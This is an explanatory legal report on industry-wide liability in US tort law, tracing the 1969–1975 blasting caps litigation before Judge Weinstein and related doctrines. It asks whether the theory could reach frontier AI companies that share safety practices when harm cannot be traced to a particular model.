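# Industry-wide liability: the blasting caps case and the shared safety practices of AI companies

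## Tort liability when the wrongdoer cannot be identified

Industry-wide liability is a theory in United States tort law under which the members of a small industry that jointly controlled a risk may be jointly liable for harm from that risk, even if nobody can tell which of them made the product that caused the harm. The theory comes from a federal trial court in New York, where children injured by blasting caps, the small detonators that set off dynamite, sued nearly all the American makers. In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc*, Judge Jack B. Weinstein (1972) departed from the usual rule and concluded that in some circumstances an entire industry may be liable for the harm its operations cause.

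### The ordinary rule

A tort is a wrongful act or omission, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim a remedy, usually money. Most American tort law is state law, and judges built most of it case by case. The commonest tort is negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that the plaintiff, the person who sues, must ordinarily prove:

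- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff some standard of care. A company that makes ladders owes reasonable care to the people it should expect to climb them.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that standard. Judges weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the cost of preventing it, so a small chance of death can call for costlier precautions than a large chance of a bruise.
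- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises. Bodily injury and damage to property qualify. Courts are warier of purely financial losses such as lost revenue.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is direct enough that it is fair to make the defendant pay. Harm that nobody could have foreseen usually fails this second test.

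Under strict product liability, a seller can be liable even if it took every reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. A missing warning can count as a defect. Judges give two main reasons for this rule. The manufacturer is best placed to find and remove dangers, which Weinstein labels "incentive," and it can spread the cost of the remaining accidents over everyone who buys the product, which Weinstein labels "risk allocation." The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* says that the adoption of strict liability, beginning in the 1960s, made it substantially easier for people injured by defective products to recover damages.

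Strict liability did not help a plaintiff who could not name the maker, because it removes the need to prove fault but not the need to prove causation. Justice Mosk (1980) stated the general rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California case about a drug for pregnant women. The plaintiff must show that the injury came from the defendant's act or from something under the defendant's control. For a product, that means proving who made it. The rule is obviously fair in that a company made to pay for injuries from a rival's defective ladder would be paying for a danger it did not create and perhaps could not have prevented, while the rival would pay nothing and have less reason to build a better ladder.

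The standard of proof makes the rule even harder to satisfy. In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that a fact is more likely than not. Suppose ten companies sell identical ladders in equal numbers, one of the ladders collapses, and a fire destroys it before anyone reads the label. The chance that any given company made it is 10 percent, so a plaintiff who sues all ten will lose every claim, even though one of them is responsible. Evidence of who made a product can disappear in ordinary ways. Some products destroy themselves in use, and some injuries appear only decades after the sale, when the receipts are gone.

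### Four exceptions

The best-known exception arose from a quail hunt in California on November 20, 1945. Charles Summers was hunting with two other men, Tice and Simonson, who both carried 12-gauge shotguns. Summers walked up a hill in plain view of them. Tice flushed a quail, which flew between them and Summers, and both men fired at it in the direction of Summers, who was 75 yards away. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another hit him in the lip. The trial judge found both shooters negligent but evidently could not tell whose pellet had hit the eye, the injury that accounted for most of the damages.

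The two men argued that they had not acted together and that the evidence did not show which of them had caused the injury. On ordinary principles this was a good defence. Without other evidence, each man was equally likely to have fired the shot, and a plaintiff must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Justice Richardson, who dissented from Mosk's opinion, quotes the torts scholar William Prosser, who wrote that the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant when the probabilities are at best evenly balanced.

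The California Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the judgment against both hunters, without dissent. In *Summers v. Tice*, Justice Carter (1948) reasoned that both men were wrongdoers and had together put Summers in the unfair position of having to identify which one had shot him. If one could escape for lack of proof, so could the other, and Summers would get nothing. It was therefore for the hunters "each to absolve himself if he can". In a burden shift like this, once the plaintiff has proved certain facts, each defendant loses unless it proves that it did not cause the harm.

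Earlier courts had reached the same result in hunting cases by treating the shooters as partners in a common act. Carter thought this stretched the idea of a common act, and preferred to base the rule openly on the injustice of letting two negligent people escape liability. Lawyers now call the rule alternative liability, and the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, includes it. The rule applies only if every defendant was at fault. In 1978 a California appeals court rejected the claim of a man injured by a defective fencing saber that was later mixed up with others. He had sued both possible makers, but only one had made a defective saber, and he could not show which.

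Concert of action, an older doctrine, covers people who take part in someone else's wrong. If two drivers race on a public road and one of them hits a third car, the other driver is liable too, even with proof of which car hit it. A tacit understanding between the participants is enough, and so is substantial help or encouragement from someone who knows that the conduct is wrongful.

Market share liability, which the California court created in Sindell, applies to interchangeable products. A plaintiff who cannot identify the maker, through no fault of her own, sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the product. Each company pays a fraction of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proves that it could not have made the item that harmed her. A company with a fifth of the market pays a fifth of the damages in every such case. Over many cases, it pays about the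 same total as if plaintiffs could always identify the maker and it had to pay all the damages in one case in five.

Industry-wide liability depends on who controlled the danger. The plaintiff must show that the members of a small industry jointly set their products' safety features, by agreement or common practice, that each of them breached a duty of care, and that one of them probably made the item. The burden of proof then shifts, as it did to the hunters, and each company must prove that it did not make the item. Weinstein built the theory largely from the two older ones, taking the idea that a group can create a risk together from concert of action and the burden shift from alternative liability.

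| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | What each liable defendant pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative liability | Every defendant was at fault and one of them caused the harm | The whole, unless it proves it was not the one |
| Concert of action | A common plan or tacit understanding to do wrong, or knowing and substantial help | The whole |
| Market share liability | An interchangeable product, and defendants who sold a substantial share of it | Usually its share of sales, unless it proves it could not have made the item |
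| Industry-wide liability | Joint control of the risk by a small industry, fault by each defendant, and a probability above one half that one of them made the item | The whole, unless it proves the item was not its own |

"The whole" in the last column refers to joint and several liability. The plaintiff can make any liable defendant pay all of the damages, and that defendant must then seek contributions from the others. Carter left the wrongdoers to work out the division among themselves. This is a serious risk for a solvent company whose co-defendants cannot pay. Suppose a court awards $10 million against five makers with equal sales, and four of them are bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the fifth pays $10 million, and its claims against the others are worth little or nothing. Under market share liability in its usual form, it pays $2 million, and the plaintiff does not recover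 the other $8 million.

### Three meanings of "enterprise liability"

Courts and lawyers often call the blasting caps theory "enterprise liability". The term is confusing because it has at least two other meanings, one of which appears in the blasting caps opinion.

The first meaning is the one above, an industry answering as a group for a risk that its members controlled together.

The second is the policy that a business should bear the losses typical of its activity, whether or not anyone was careless, because they are a predictable cost of doing business and the business can insure against them. Workers' compensation rests on this idea, as does, in part, the rule that an employer pays when an employee hits someone while driving on company business. Weinstein quotes a treatise that describes such losses as "the more or less inevitable toll of a lawful enterprise". In this sense enterprise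 liability is an argument for strict liability, and it can apply to a single company whose identity is known.

The third belongs to company law and deals with a wrongdoer who is known but cannot pay. An owner might put a dangerous factory into one corporation with few assets and keep the profits in a sister corporation that only does the marketing. A court that treats the two as a single enterprise lets the injured person collect from the sister corporation.

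Weinstein discusses enterprise liability mainly in the second sense, as a problem related to joint control of risk but distinct from it. He then writes of holding the explosives industry jointly liable "on enterprise liability grounds", which may be why the whole theory came to be called that. Mosk found "industry-wide" liability the more accurate term, and this report uses it only in the first sense from here on. The distinction matters because a proposal to impose "enterprise liability" on AI developers could mean any of the three, and only the first covers cases where nobody can identify the maker.

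### How much a trial court's early ruling binds

The blasting caps opinion is a ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to throw out the plaintiff's complaint before either side has had to prove anything. The judge takes the factual allegations in it as true and considers whether the law would then give the plaintiff any remedy. In 1972 the test heavily favoured plaintiffs, because the defendant had to show "beyond doubt" that the plaintiff could prove no set of facts that would justify relief. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more of plaintiffs, who must now allege facts that make their claim plausible.

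A judge who denies such a motion has not found anyone liable. Weinstein said explicitly that he had not yet decided even whether the manufacturers owed each child a duty of reasonable care, because that depended on evidence about risks and costs that no one had presented. He also assumed for the time being that the United States had a single national tort law, which it does not. This let him postpone deciding which state's law applied.

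A final judgment from the same court would also have bound few people beyond the parties. Federal trial judges sit in district courts, the lowest of three levels. According to a leading treatise quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2011), a district judge's decision does not bind judges in other districts, other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a different case. In addition, a federal court that hears an injury claim between citizens of different states generally applies state law, and each state's highest court has final authority over what that law is. A federal judge in New York therefore cannot settle the tort law of any state, including New York.

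Another judge could still adopt the opinion's reasoning, and lawyers have cited it for half a century in the hope that one will. But eight years after the opinion, Mosk wrote only that it had "suggested" the theory, because its standing as authority was uncertain.

### The question for AI

Two features of the blasting caps dispute may recur with AI. Only a few companies (frontier AI companies) develop the most capable general-purpose models, and they share some of their safety practices, partly through industry bodies. Some of the harm their systems do may also be hard to trace. A person who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot normally knows whose chatbot it was and can sue that company under the ordinary rule. But a victim of fraud carried out with AI-written messages may have only the messages, and a hospital whose computers were attacked may have only the code left behind.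 Text and code do not always show which model produced them. If such a victim could prove that the companies had agreed on how much safety testing was enough, and that it was too little, could a court require each company to prove that the model was not its own?

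## The blasting cap litigation, 1969 to 1975

The litigation began in 1969, when 43 injured children and parents sued the explosives industry in the federal trial court in Brooklyn. They made 230 claims against 15 defendants and asked for more than $200 million. The defendants included nearly all the American makers of blasting caps and their trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME). Judge Weinstein published four rulings on the litigation between 1970 and 1974, none of which decided whether the industry had to pay for anyone's injuries.

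### The antitrust claims

Forty-four of the claims relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs alleged that the makers had conspired to eliminate competition on safety by holding back safer caps and leaving off proper labels. Because these claims arose under federal law, a federal court could hear them even if the plaintiff and the maker were from the same state.

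Weinstein (1970), in *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont De Nemours & Co*, dismissed all 44 claims as too late. Congress had set a four-year limit on private antitrust suits in 1955, and the last explosion in the complaint happened in 1961, eight years before the plaintiffs sued. The plaintiffs argued that the time limit should not run against children. State laws often pause such limits until a child grows up, but Weinstein found no such pause in the antitrust statute. Congress had considered exceptions and included only one, which concerned antitrust cases brought by the government. Weinstein also reasoned that a relative or friend will usually sue on behalf of an injured child, as the parents eventually did here.

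The secrecy of the alleged conspiracy did not help the plaintiffs either. They had known about each injury since the explosion that caused it, and Weinstein held that merely keeping quiet about a conspiracy is not fraud. Conspiracies are secret by nature, so treating silence as fraud would have made the time limit almost meaningless.

Weinstein therefore never decided whether an agreement to leave off warnings could break the antitrust laws. The plaintiffs might have had trouble even if they had sued in time, because the statute that allows private antitrust suits covers people injured in their "business or property", which does not obviously describe a child hurt by an explosion.

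Without the antitrust claims, the state-law claims could not stay in the Brooklyn court. A federal court can hear an ordinary injury claim on its own only if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant. The Halls and the IME were both from New York, and other plaintiffs came from Virginia, as did one of the manufacturers, Olin Mathieson. Weinstein gave the plaintiffs 30 days to file a new complaint, limited to people these problems did not affect.

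### Two narrower cases

The plaintiffs' lawyers, Jerome Edelman and Melvin Block, continued with two narrower cases. In the first, still called *Hall*, three families remained, with five injured children among them. The families dropped the IME as a defendant so that the New York family could stay in federal court, which left Du Pont and Hercules as the only defendants.

The three families could now name the maker of each cap. They said that Hercules had made the caps that injured the Hall children in Suffolk County, New York, in April 1956 and the Briese children in Bismarck, North Dakota, that July, and that Du Pont had made the cap that injured the Ball child in Ohio in 1961. But each family still wanted to hold both companies liable for its injuries.

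Thirteen other children brought the second case, *Chance*, in September 1970. They had been injured in 12 unrelated accidents between 1955 and 1959, in Alabama, California, Maryland, Montana, Nevada, North Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Washington and West Virginia. None of them could say who had made the cap that injured them. They sued the IME and six companies: Du Pont, Hercules, Atlas, American Cyanamid, Olin Mathieson and Austin Powder. None of the defendants was based in any of the ten states, which avoided the problem that had defeated the first complaint.

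Weinstein writes at the start of his 1972 opinion that the two cases arose from 18 separate accidents. In total, he describes 15 accidents involving 18 children, so 18 is probably the number of children.

### What the children alleged and how the makers answered

The *Chance* plaintiffs described each accident in much the same way. A child had got hold of a cap that carried no warning and was easy to set off, and it had exploded. The complaint apparently did not explain how each child obtained the cap. In the West Virginia accident, according to a 1957 newspaper report, two boys were playing with a cap that a worker had brought out of the mines. Usually the only reliable evidence of a cap's manufacturer was the marking on its casing, which the explosion often destroyed.

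The plaintiffs said that the makers knew children were getting hurt. The IME collected accident reports, and the plaintiffs submitted tables, said to come from its data, showing 86 to 137 known accidents a year from 1955 to 1959. That is at least 430 accidents in five years, while *Chance* concerned only 12. The makers did not deny knowing about the accidents.

According to the complaint, the makers had responded through the IME with inadequate placards and printed notices warning users and the public. It alleged that they had also discussed putting a warning on each cap, jointly rejected the idea, and lobbied against a bill that would have required it. The plaintiffs argued that the absence of warnings on individual caps, which by their account lasted until 1965, therefore resulted from a conscious agreement. Warnings on the caps themselves mattered because a child who finds a cap on the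 ground usually finds it without its box, and so without any warning on the box or on a leaflet inside.

The makers replied that they had taken every reasonable and feasible step. They doubted that it had been technically possible in the 1950s to label individual caps or to make caps that a child could not easily set off, and said that either would have been expensive. They added that a warning on the cap might not have prevented the accidents.

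The first of these points was probably their best. If makers did start labelling caps in 1965, that would show only that they could do it by then, and the *Chance* accidents had all happened by 1959. But the casings apparently already carried some mark identifying the maker. A maker's mark may have been easier to apply than a legible warning, but a jury might have asked why a company could print one and not the other. Courts often treat the cost of a label as trivial compared with a risk of serious harm. Weinstein accepted that this case might be an exception, but said he could not settle the question without evidence.

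The makers also argued that they owed these children nothing, because they sold the caps for blasting and had never dealt with the children, and because a cap reached a child only when someone else had been careless with it. Du Pont had won an earlier case on similar grounds. It had made detonators for the US Army to strict wartime specifications, and the courts held that it could not have foreseen that an untrained person would later use them in a way nobody intended.

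Weinstein thought the *Chance* allegations were different because these makers had apparently been free to choose their own designs and had known that children were finding the caps. He wrote that a manufacturer cannot ignore a probable misuse of its product. Even in the nineteenth century, when landowners owed trespassers very little, many courts had expected railway companies to lock their turntables because children were likely to play on them. Another person's carelessness also does not excuse a company whose own fault was failing to guard against that carelessness.

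### The rulings of May 1972

Weinstein decided the makers' motions in both cases in a single opinion on May 18, 1972. He let the *Chance* children's negligence and strict liability claims go forward on the theory of industry-wide liability, including its shift in the burden of proof. He dismissed their claims for assault because they had not alleged that anyone meant to hurt them. He also dismissed conspiracy as a separate ground for damages, since the alleged agreement served only as evidence of joint activity.

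In *Hall*, Weinstein refused joint liability for two reasons. First, the families were making a claim about a whole industry against only two of its members, chosen because theirs were the only caps that any of the families could identify. Weinstein called this method of selection "arbitrary." Second, the families did not need the theory. The Halls could sue Hercules under the ordinary rule, and Weinstein saw no benefit to them in adding Du Pont. Industry-wide liability was a novel principle that would put heavy burdens on courts and companies, and he saw no reason to extend it to people who already had a satisfactory remedy.

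| | *Hall* | *Chance* |
|---|---|---|
| Injured children | 5 | 13 |
| Accidents | 3, in New York, North Dakota and Ohio, 1956 to 1961 | 12, in ten other states, 1955 to 1959 |
| Defendants in May 1972 | Du Pont and Hercules | Six companies and the IME |
| Could the plaintiffs name the maker? | Yes | No |
| Joint liability | Refused | Allowed to go forward |

Each family in *Hall* was left with a claim against the alleged maker of the cap. Weinstein kept the Hall children's claim in Brooklyn and sent the other two families' claims to federal courts in North Dakota and Ohio. Lloyd Hall, the children's father, lost his claim for their medical expenses. New York law gave him three years from the accident in 1956 to sue, and it suspended that deadline for an injured child but not for a parent.

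The theory is usually known as *Hall*, after the case in which it failed, probably because the two cases share one published opinion and *Hall* comes first in its title. A lawyer who cites *Hall* in support of industry-wide liability is relying on the ruling in *Chance*. The ruling in *Hall* is better authority for a limit on the theory, that a plaintiff who can identify the maker should sue the maker.

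### Which state's law?

The accidents in *Chance* had happened in ten states, and a single trial would be close to unmanageable if ten different tort laws applied. But if each child sued in a local court, each would have to prove the same alleged agreement separately, which Weinstein thought unfair. He proposed that the Brooklyn court decide whether the makers had acted jointly, and that courts near each accident then deal with its particular facts.

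The plan made most sense if New York law governed joint liability in every claim. New York courts apply the law of whichever state has the greatest interest in the issue. No child in *Chance* came from New York and no accident had happened there, so the plaintiffs had to show that the industry had made its labeling decision in New York, through the IME's office.

Later that year, in *Chance v. E. I. Du Pont De Nemours & Co*, Weinstein (1972) held that he would decide this point himself, without a jury. A federal appeals court had suggested in 1971 that a defendant was entitled to a jury when facts of this kind overlapped with the main dispute. Weinstein thought the lawyers in that case had not argued the jury question properly, and that a jury could not do the delicate weighing New York's approach required. His findings would serve only to decide whether to split up the case and move it,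 and a jury would still determine the facts for itself at a trial.

### The 1974 finding of a joint decision

After a hearing with documents and live witnesses, Weinstein (1974), in *Chance v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Company, Inc*, found that the industry had made a joint decision not to label individual caps. Most summaries of the case omit this finding because they stop at 1972. It is the only finding on the central allegation in any of the four Brooklyn rulings, and it favoured the children. But the children still had to prove where the companies had made the decision.

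Weinstein's description of the IME explains why they could not. The association dated from 1913 and existed to further the industry's general welfare and promote safety in transporting, storing and using explosives. Each year its executive committee elected a secretary-treasurer, who ran the New York office with four full-time employees and one part-time employee. A safety consultant worked from Wilmington, Delaware. Members paid dues in proportion to their share of the industry's sales.

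Standing committees of manufacturers' representatives, not the staff, held whatever power the IME had to set policy for the industry. Most of these committees met outside New York. The main exception was the public relations committee, which ran the campaign to teach people about the danger of blasting caps. The campaign began with news releases and radio spots and grew to include school mailings, television spots and magazine advertisements. The New York office sent this material all over the country, including to each of the ten states where the children lived. Weinstein did not count the campaign as deciding what to print on the caps.

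The plaintiffs' oldest piece of evidence was a minute of the IME's standardization committee from May 12, 1927. The IME had asked a subcommittee what warnings to put inside boxes of caps, and the subcommittee's report recommended printed inserts and warning labels on boxes and cartons. The standardization committee met in Cincinnati to consider the report. The minute records that the committee decided it was "impractical to mark each individual cap" and recommended against attempting it. The report was approved in Atlantic City the following month.

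The minute shows that, 28 years before the first of the *Chance* accidents, representatives of competing companies considered the precaution that the children said was missing. But it also records a practical reason for rejecting the idea, which supports the makers' feasibility defence, at least for 1927. Weinstein did not decide whether this rejection amounted to a decision by the whole industry. Even if it did, he wrote, it had little to do with New York, because the subcommittee had worked in Wilmington and the committees had met in Ohio and New Jersey.

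The other important episode began in May 1954, when Clifford Young, a congressman from Nevada, introduced a bill to bar blasting caps from interstate commerce unless they were stamped or labelled as dangerous. Hercules was the first company to respond, and it acted alone. Its representatives told Young that labelling each cap could do more harm than good by making the caps attractive to children. They also described the industry's education programme, and Young asked them what labelling would cost.

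The companies then worked on an answer together. IME members based in Wilmington met that November to discuss it, and in December a Hercules executive asked the IME to gather the figures. Each company sent its own estimate to the secretary-treasurer, who combined them into one number so that no company would see a competitor's costs. In January 1955 two IME committees discussed the matter at the Waldorf Astoria in New York, and the industry appointed a delegation, which gave Young the figure in Washington in March. He apparently decided not to press the bill.

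Weinstein found that the companies had agreed on a common position at the January meeting and had, on this occasion, delegated some of their authority to the IME. This was the plaintiffs' best evidence of joint action in New York, and it dated from the year in which the accidents in *Chance* began. But it was also the only time in about 50 years that the evidence showed the industry making label policy in New York. Otherwise, the evidence was consistent with the makers settling matters directly with one another by telephone, by letter and in meetings at their own offices.

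Weinstein states the finding of a joint decision in one sentence and does not say when the companies made the decision or which of them took part. He describes two episodes at length. He left the meaning of the first open, and the second concerned a common position on a bill, which is not quite the same as an agreement about how to make a product. The finding also did not bind anyone at a later trial. It shows that a judge who had seen the documents and heard witnesses believed that the industry had acted together, but it does not show that the decision was negligent. Weinstein was careful to use the words "tortious at all" about the decisions only after an "if".

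In the 1974 ruling, Weinstein also corrects his description of the six companies, which he had called manufacturers in both of his 1972 opinions. He now counts five manufacturers and one distributor, Austin Powder, which sold blasting caps but did not make them. The change matters for a theory about who designed a danger, since a distributor may have had no say in what the makers printed on their caps. The number of defendants in 1969 is an even poorer guide to the size of the industry. The list of lawyers that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York printed with the 1970 ruling includes counsel for four individuals. The plaintiffs had sued them partly as trustees of West Coast Powder and Pacific Powder, neither of which was a defendant in *Chance*.

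### Transfer to ten states

Weinstein wrote that he would have been inclined to apply New York law to joint liability if the industry had made significant decisions about labels there. As it was, he concluded that a New York court would apply the law of the state where each accident happened. He also considered using the law of the state where the cap was made, but nobody knew where that was, and the children had sued the whole industry because of the same gap in the evidence.

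The judge was unhappy with this result. If the industry had acted together at all, it had done so nationally, and he thought the rules for choosing between state laws were inadequate for that. A federal standard might have been the most appropriate solution, but Congress had not passed one and he did not think a judge should invent it. People suing AI companies over a shared safety practice could face the same difficulty, because companies that decide on such practices by video call and email may not do so in any particular state.

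With New York law ruled out, Weinstein saw little reason to keep the cases together. He thought no jury could keep the different states' rules straight. The witnesses, police reports and hospital records were near the accident sites. Local jurors would also understand local conditions. A West Virginia jury, for example, could best judge whether blasting caps were familiar objects around coal mines. The lawyers had already gathered their evidence jointly, so the children would keep that benefit if the cases were split. He separated the claims and sent each to the federal court for the district where the accident had happened.

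The transfer made the theory much harder to use. A US Supreme Court rule required the new courts to apply New York's method of choosing between state laws, and Weinstein had concluded that this method called for the law of the state where each accident happened. Each court would therefore have to decide whether its own state accepted joint liability for an industry, and the children might have ended up with ten different answers, since Weinstein noted that the states had given the question little attention.

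One of the transferred cases, *Lehtonen v. E. I. DuPont DeNemours & Co., Inc* (Smith, 1975), reached Chief Judge Russell E. Smith of the federal court in Montana. William Randy Lehtonen sought damages for injuries from a blasting cap explosion. Edelman and Block still represented him, now with a local firm in Butte. Smith issued his opinion on February 11, 1975.

It is unclear how *Lehtonen* ended, or whether any of the other *Chance* claims led to a judgment on the joint theory. The North Dakota and Ohio cases that came out of *Hall* did not test the theory, because Weinstein had reduced each to a claim against one known manufacturer before transferring them. The litigation is therefore not an established example of an industry having to pay under the theory.

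## What plaintiffs must show to prove joint control of a risk

Most of the reasoning behind industry-wide liability is in part D of the 1972 opinion, where Weinstein asked whether competing companies could be jointly responsible for caps they had made separately.

### Three problems behind joint liability

He started from a treatise's list of four situations in which courts had traditionally made several people jointly liable:

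- They knowingly took part in the same wrongful act.
- They all neglected a duty that they shared, such as keeping up a common wall.
- They had a special relationship, such as employer and employee.
- They acted separately, but their acts combined to cause harm that nobody could divide between them, as when several factories pollute the same stream.

Competitors that agree to leave the same warning off their products fit the first description. If they each leave it off without an agreement, they may fit none of the four descriptions.

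Weinstein thought courts in all these cases had been dealing with three problems. The first was group control of a danger, because the law has to deter people who create a hazard together as well as people who create one alone. The second was who should bear the cost of accidents that an activity will predictably cause. He would place it on whoever can best reduce those accidents, a policy he called "enterprise liability". The third was fairness in proof, because an innocent person should not go without compensation when the evidence of causation is in the defendants' hands or does not exist.

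Each problem can arise without the others. The victim of a street race usually knows which racer hit him, so proof is not a problem. *Summers v. Tice* raised only the problem of proof, because the hunters had no common plan. An employer may have to pay for an accident an employee caused by doing something the employer had forbidden. The children's claims in *Chance* raised all three problems, and the judge discussed them under separate headings.

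### Control without a conspiracy or shared profits

The makers argued that cooperating on safety through their trade association, the IME, did not give them joint control of the risk. They said companies had joint control only if they had conspired to hurt someone on purpose or had gone into business together as partners or in a joint venture. A joint venture, they said, required an agreement to share profits and to pursue a few business aims over a short period. The IME's members shared no profits, and the association had existed for decades.

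If the makers were right, hardly any trade association could expose its members to joint liability. Weinstein answered the point about conspiracy with an 1896 New York case in which two defendants raced horses in a crowded street. Neither meant to hurt anyone, and only one was involved in the collision, but the court upheld a verdict against both because the race itself had created the danger. Weinstein concluded that when a group clearly controls a risk together, it matters much less which member physically caused the injury.

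The racers were careless in the same street at the same moment, and neither could have raced alone, but a cap maker could have left off a warning whatever its competitors did. The comparison therefore works best if the makers had agreed to leave warnings off their caps, since the agreement might have stopped a company that would otherwise have included one.

Another of his examples is closer to ordinary business. After an explosion at a powder magazine, a New York court in 1898 found the owner, the tenant and the buyer of the powder all liable because all three had taken part in storing it there.

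For the argument about profits, he relied on Chief Justice Traynor's 1968 opinion in *Connor v. Great Western Sav. & Loan Assn*, a California case about cracked houses. In 1959, a developer who had left the men's clothing trade four years earlier set out to build a large housing tract in Ventura County. Great Western, a savings and loan association, held the land for the developer and lent about $3 million for construction. Its inspectors visited every week, and it could withhold money if the work departed from the plans, but it never examined the plans for the foundations. The builder laid concrete slabs on a clay soil that swells when wet, without the precautions that soil engineers had recommended. Two years later, the foundations cracked after heavy rain.

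Traynor held that the lender and the builder were not in a joint venture, because neither shared in the other's profits or losses. But they had shared control of the development, and the lender owed the home buyers a duty to use its share of that control with reasonable care. The trial judge had dismissed the claim against Great Western for lack of evidence, and the California Supreme Court revived it.

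*Connor* is good authority for the narrow point that companies can control a risk together without sharing profits, but weaker authority for making one company pay for another's product. Great Western could be held liable only for its own negligence, and the homeowners knew exactly who had built and financed their houses. Traynor held that working with the builder did not by itself make Great Western liable for the builder's negligence. In *Chance*, by contrast, a maker might have had to pay for an injury caused by a competitor's cap.

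The decision was also fragile. The court split four to three, and Justice Mosk, in dissent, called the lender's control "mythical" because it amounted to the power to refuse a loan, which every lender has. (Mosk wrote the *Sindell* opinion on market share liability 12 years later.) The California Legislature (1969) then passed *Civil Code section 3434*, which protected lenders from claims over defects in what they finance, unless they step outside the role of a lender or take part in misrepresentations. A California appeals court pointed out in *Fox & Carskadon Financial Corp. v. San Francisco Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1975) that the statute came immediately after *Connor*, and Guitierrez (1977), in *Liability of a Construction Lender under Civil Code Section 3434*, called it an "epitaph" to the case. The statute largely undid the result in *Connor*, but it covers only lenders, so it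 did not overturn the point Weinstein needed. His opinion, written when the statute was three years old, does not mention it.

### Agreement, tacit agreement and industry-wide standards

Having rejected the makers' test, Weinstein set out three ways in which plaintiffs could prove joint control:

- **Explicit agreement.** The companies agreed about warnings or other safety features and acted together on the agreement. This is ordinary concert of action, and the minutes of a meeting might prove it.
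- **Tacit agreement.** The companies behaved alike, in a way that supports an inference that they had an understanding. They need never have put it into words.
- **An industry-wide standard.** The companies acted independently, but each followed the same standard or custom on safety.

The industry-wide standard is the boldest of these because it requires no agreement. Concert of action had always required at least a common understanding, as the judge noted earlier in his opinion. Under the industry-wide standard, a company that had never discussed safety with a competitor could still share control of the risk with the whole industry.

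He defended the idea by arguing that competition often produces common safety standards, and that an industry with such a standard operates as a unit because it stabilises what its members spend on safety and creates a custom that influences what courts regard as reasonable care. For example, if a warning would add a cent to the cost of each cap and no maker prints one, no maker loses sales to a cheaper rival, and each can cite the others' practice when an injured person accuses it of carelessness.

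But a company can benefit from a custom without power over it. A small maker may follow the practice of larger ones because it cannot afford to do otherwise. Competing products also tend to resemble each other in most respects, and Weinstein did not explain how to distinguish ordinary similarity from a standard that turns an industry into a unit. On a broad reading, almost any common design choice would count as such a standard.

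In the judge's view, an industry-wide standard would not support joint liability in every case. Where the plaintiffs were unable to identify the individual makers, he wrote only that it "could" support a finding of joint control and a shift in the burden of proof.

This limit is sensible in practice but hard to explain as a matter of control, because whether five companies control a risk together does not depend on whether an explosion later destroys the marking on a cap. It makes more sense as a way to be fair to plaintiffs who cannot prove causation. The judge was willing to accept weaker evidence that the defendants had acted as a group when a plaintiff had no other way to recover. So although he listed the industry-wide standard as a form of joint control, it depends heavily on sympathy for such plaintiffs.

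It also had little authority from the start. The *Chance* children had alleged explicit cooperation, and Weinstein wrote that he described the other two routes only to show how much stronger their case was. Such remarks are dicta, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow, even in courts that the decision would otherwise bind.

The makers argued that even to prove joint control through an explicit agreement, the plaintiffs had to show that the IME "rigidly controlled" how its members designed, made and labelled caps, and had done so for some especially blameworthy purpose. The judge rejected both conditions. Joint control did not require any particular form of cooperation, and the group's wrong could be ordinary negligence.

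### Industry custom as evidence for both sides

Proof that every maker left off a warning helps a plaintiff show joint control, but it also helps the makers, because a company accused of negligence will usually argue that it did what everyone else in the trade did.

The leading answer to that argument comes from a case about two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 each was towing three coal barges north along the Atlantic coast. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight in fair weather. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning of stronger winds that evening, but neither tug received it, because the only radios on board belonged to the masters and were not working. Four other tows had already taken shelter, at least partly because of that morning's forecast. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tug's tow sank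 off New Jersey.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner could argue that the towing business had not yet generally adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand (1932) did not treat this as decisive. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and courts must decide what care requires. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

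Lawyers remember the case for the principle that an entire industry can be negligent, but Hand did not need that principle to decide it. He found no custom about radios, because one company supplied them to its tugs and the others left the matter to their crews. He could therefore say that the company with radios was right and the rest were too slack. The principle has lasted, and a federal court in Wisconsin cited it in 2023.

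Weinstein's reasoning depends on the principle that an industry's custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so a jury can decide that the whole industry should have done more. Without that principle, a plaintiff who proved an industry-wide standard would lose, because the same proof would show that each defendant took the accepted amount of care.

The more uniform a practice is, the better it shows joint control, but the more it also supports the companies' claim that they took reasonable care. If one maker starts printing warnings, the plaintiff can argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the others should have done the same, but will find it harder to show that the industry had a single standard. A plaintiff probably has the best case when the companies knew of a cheap precaution, considered it together and rejected it. The children in *Chance* alleged something close to that, although the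 makers disputed that labels were cheap or even feasible.

### Awareness, capacity and the size of the industry

For enterprise liability, Weinstein also required the plaintiffs to show that the makers were jointly aware of the risk and had a joint capacity to reduce or affect it.

The obvious evidence of joint awareness was the IME's collection of accident reports. A single maker was unlikely to gather nationwide information about children hurt by caps, and the judge thought it entirely reasonable for the makers to give this job to an association they paid for together. He did not say whether awareness would be joint if each company had learned of the danger separately. But he called it a critical issue whether the makers had collected and shared their knowledge as a group, which suggests that separate knowledge might not be enough.

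Joint capacity means the companies could have made the product less dangerous by acting together. If the makers were right that nobody could label individual caps in the 1950s, they could not have reduced the risk that way. They might still have reduced it in other ways, such as by making caps that were harder to set off.

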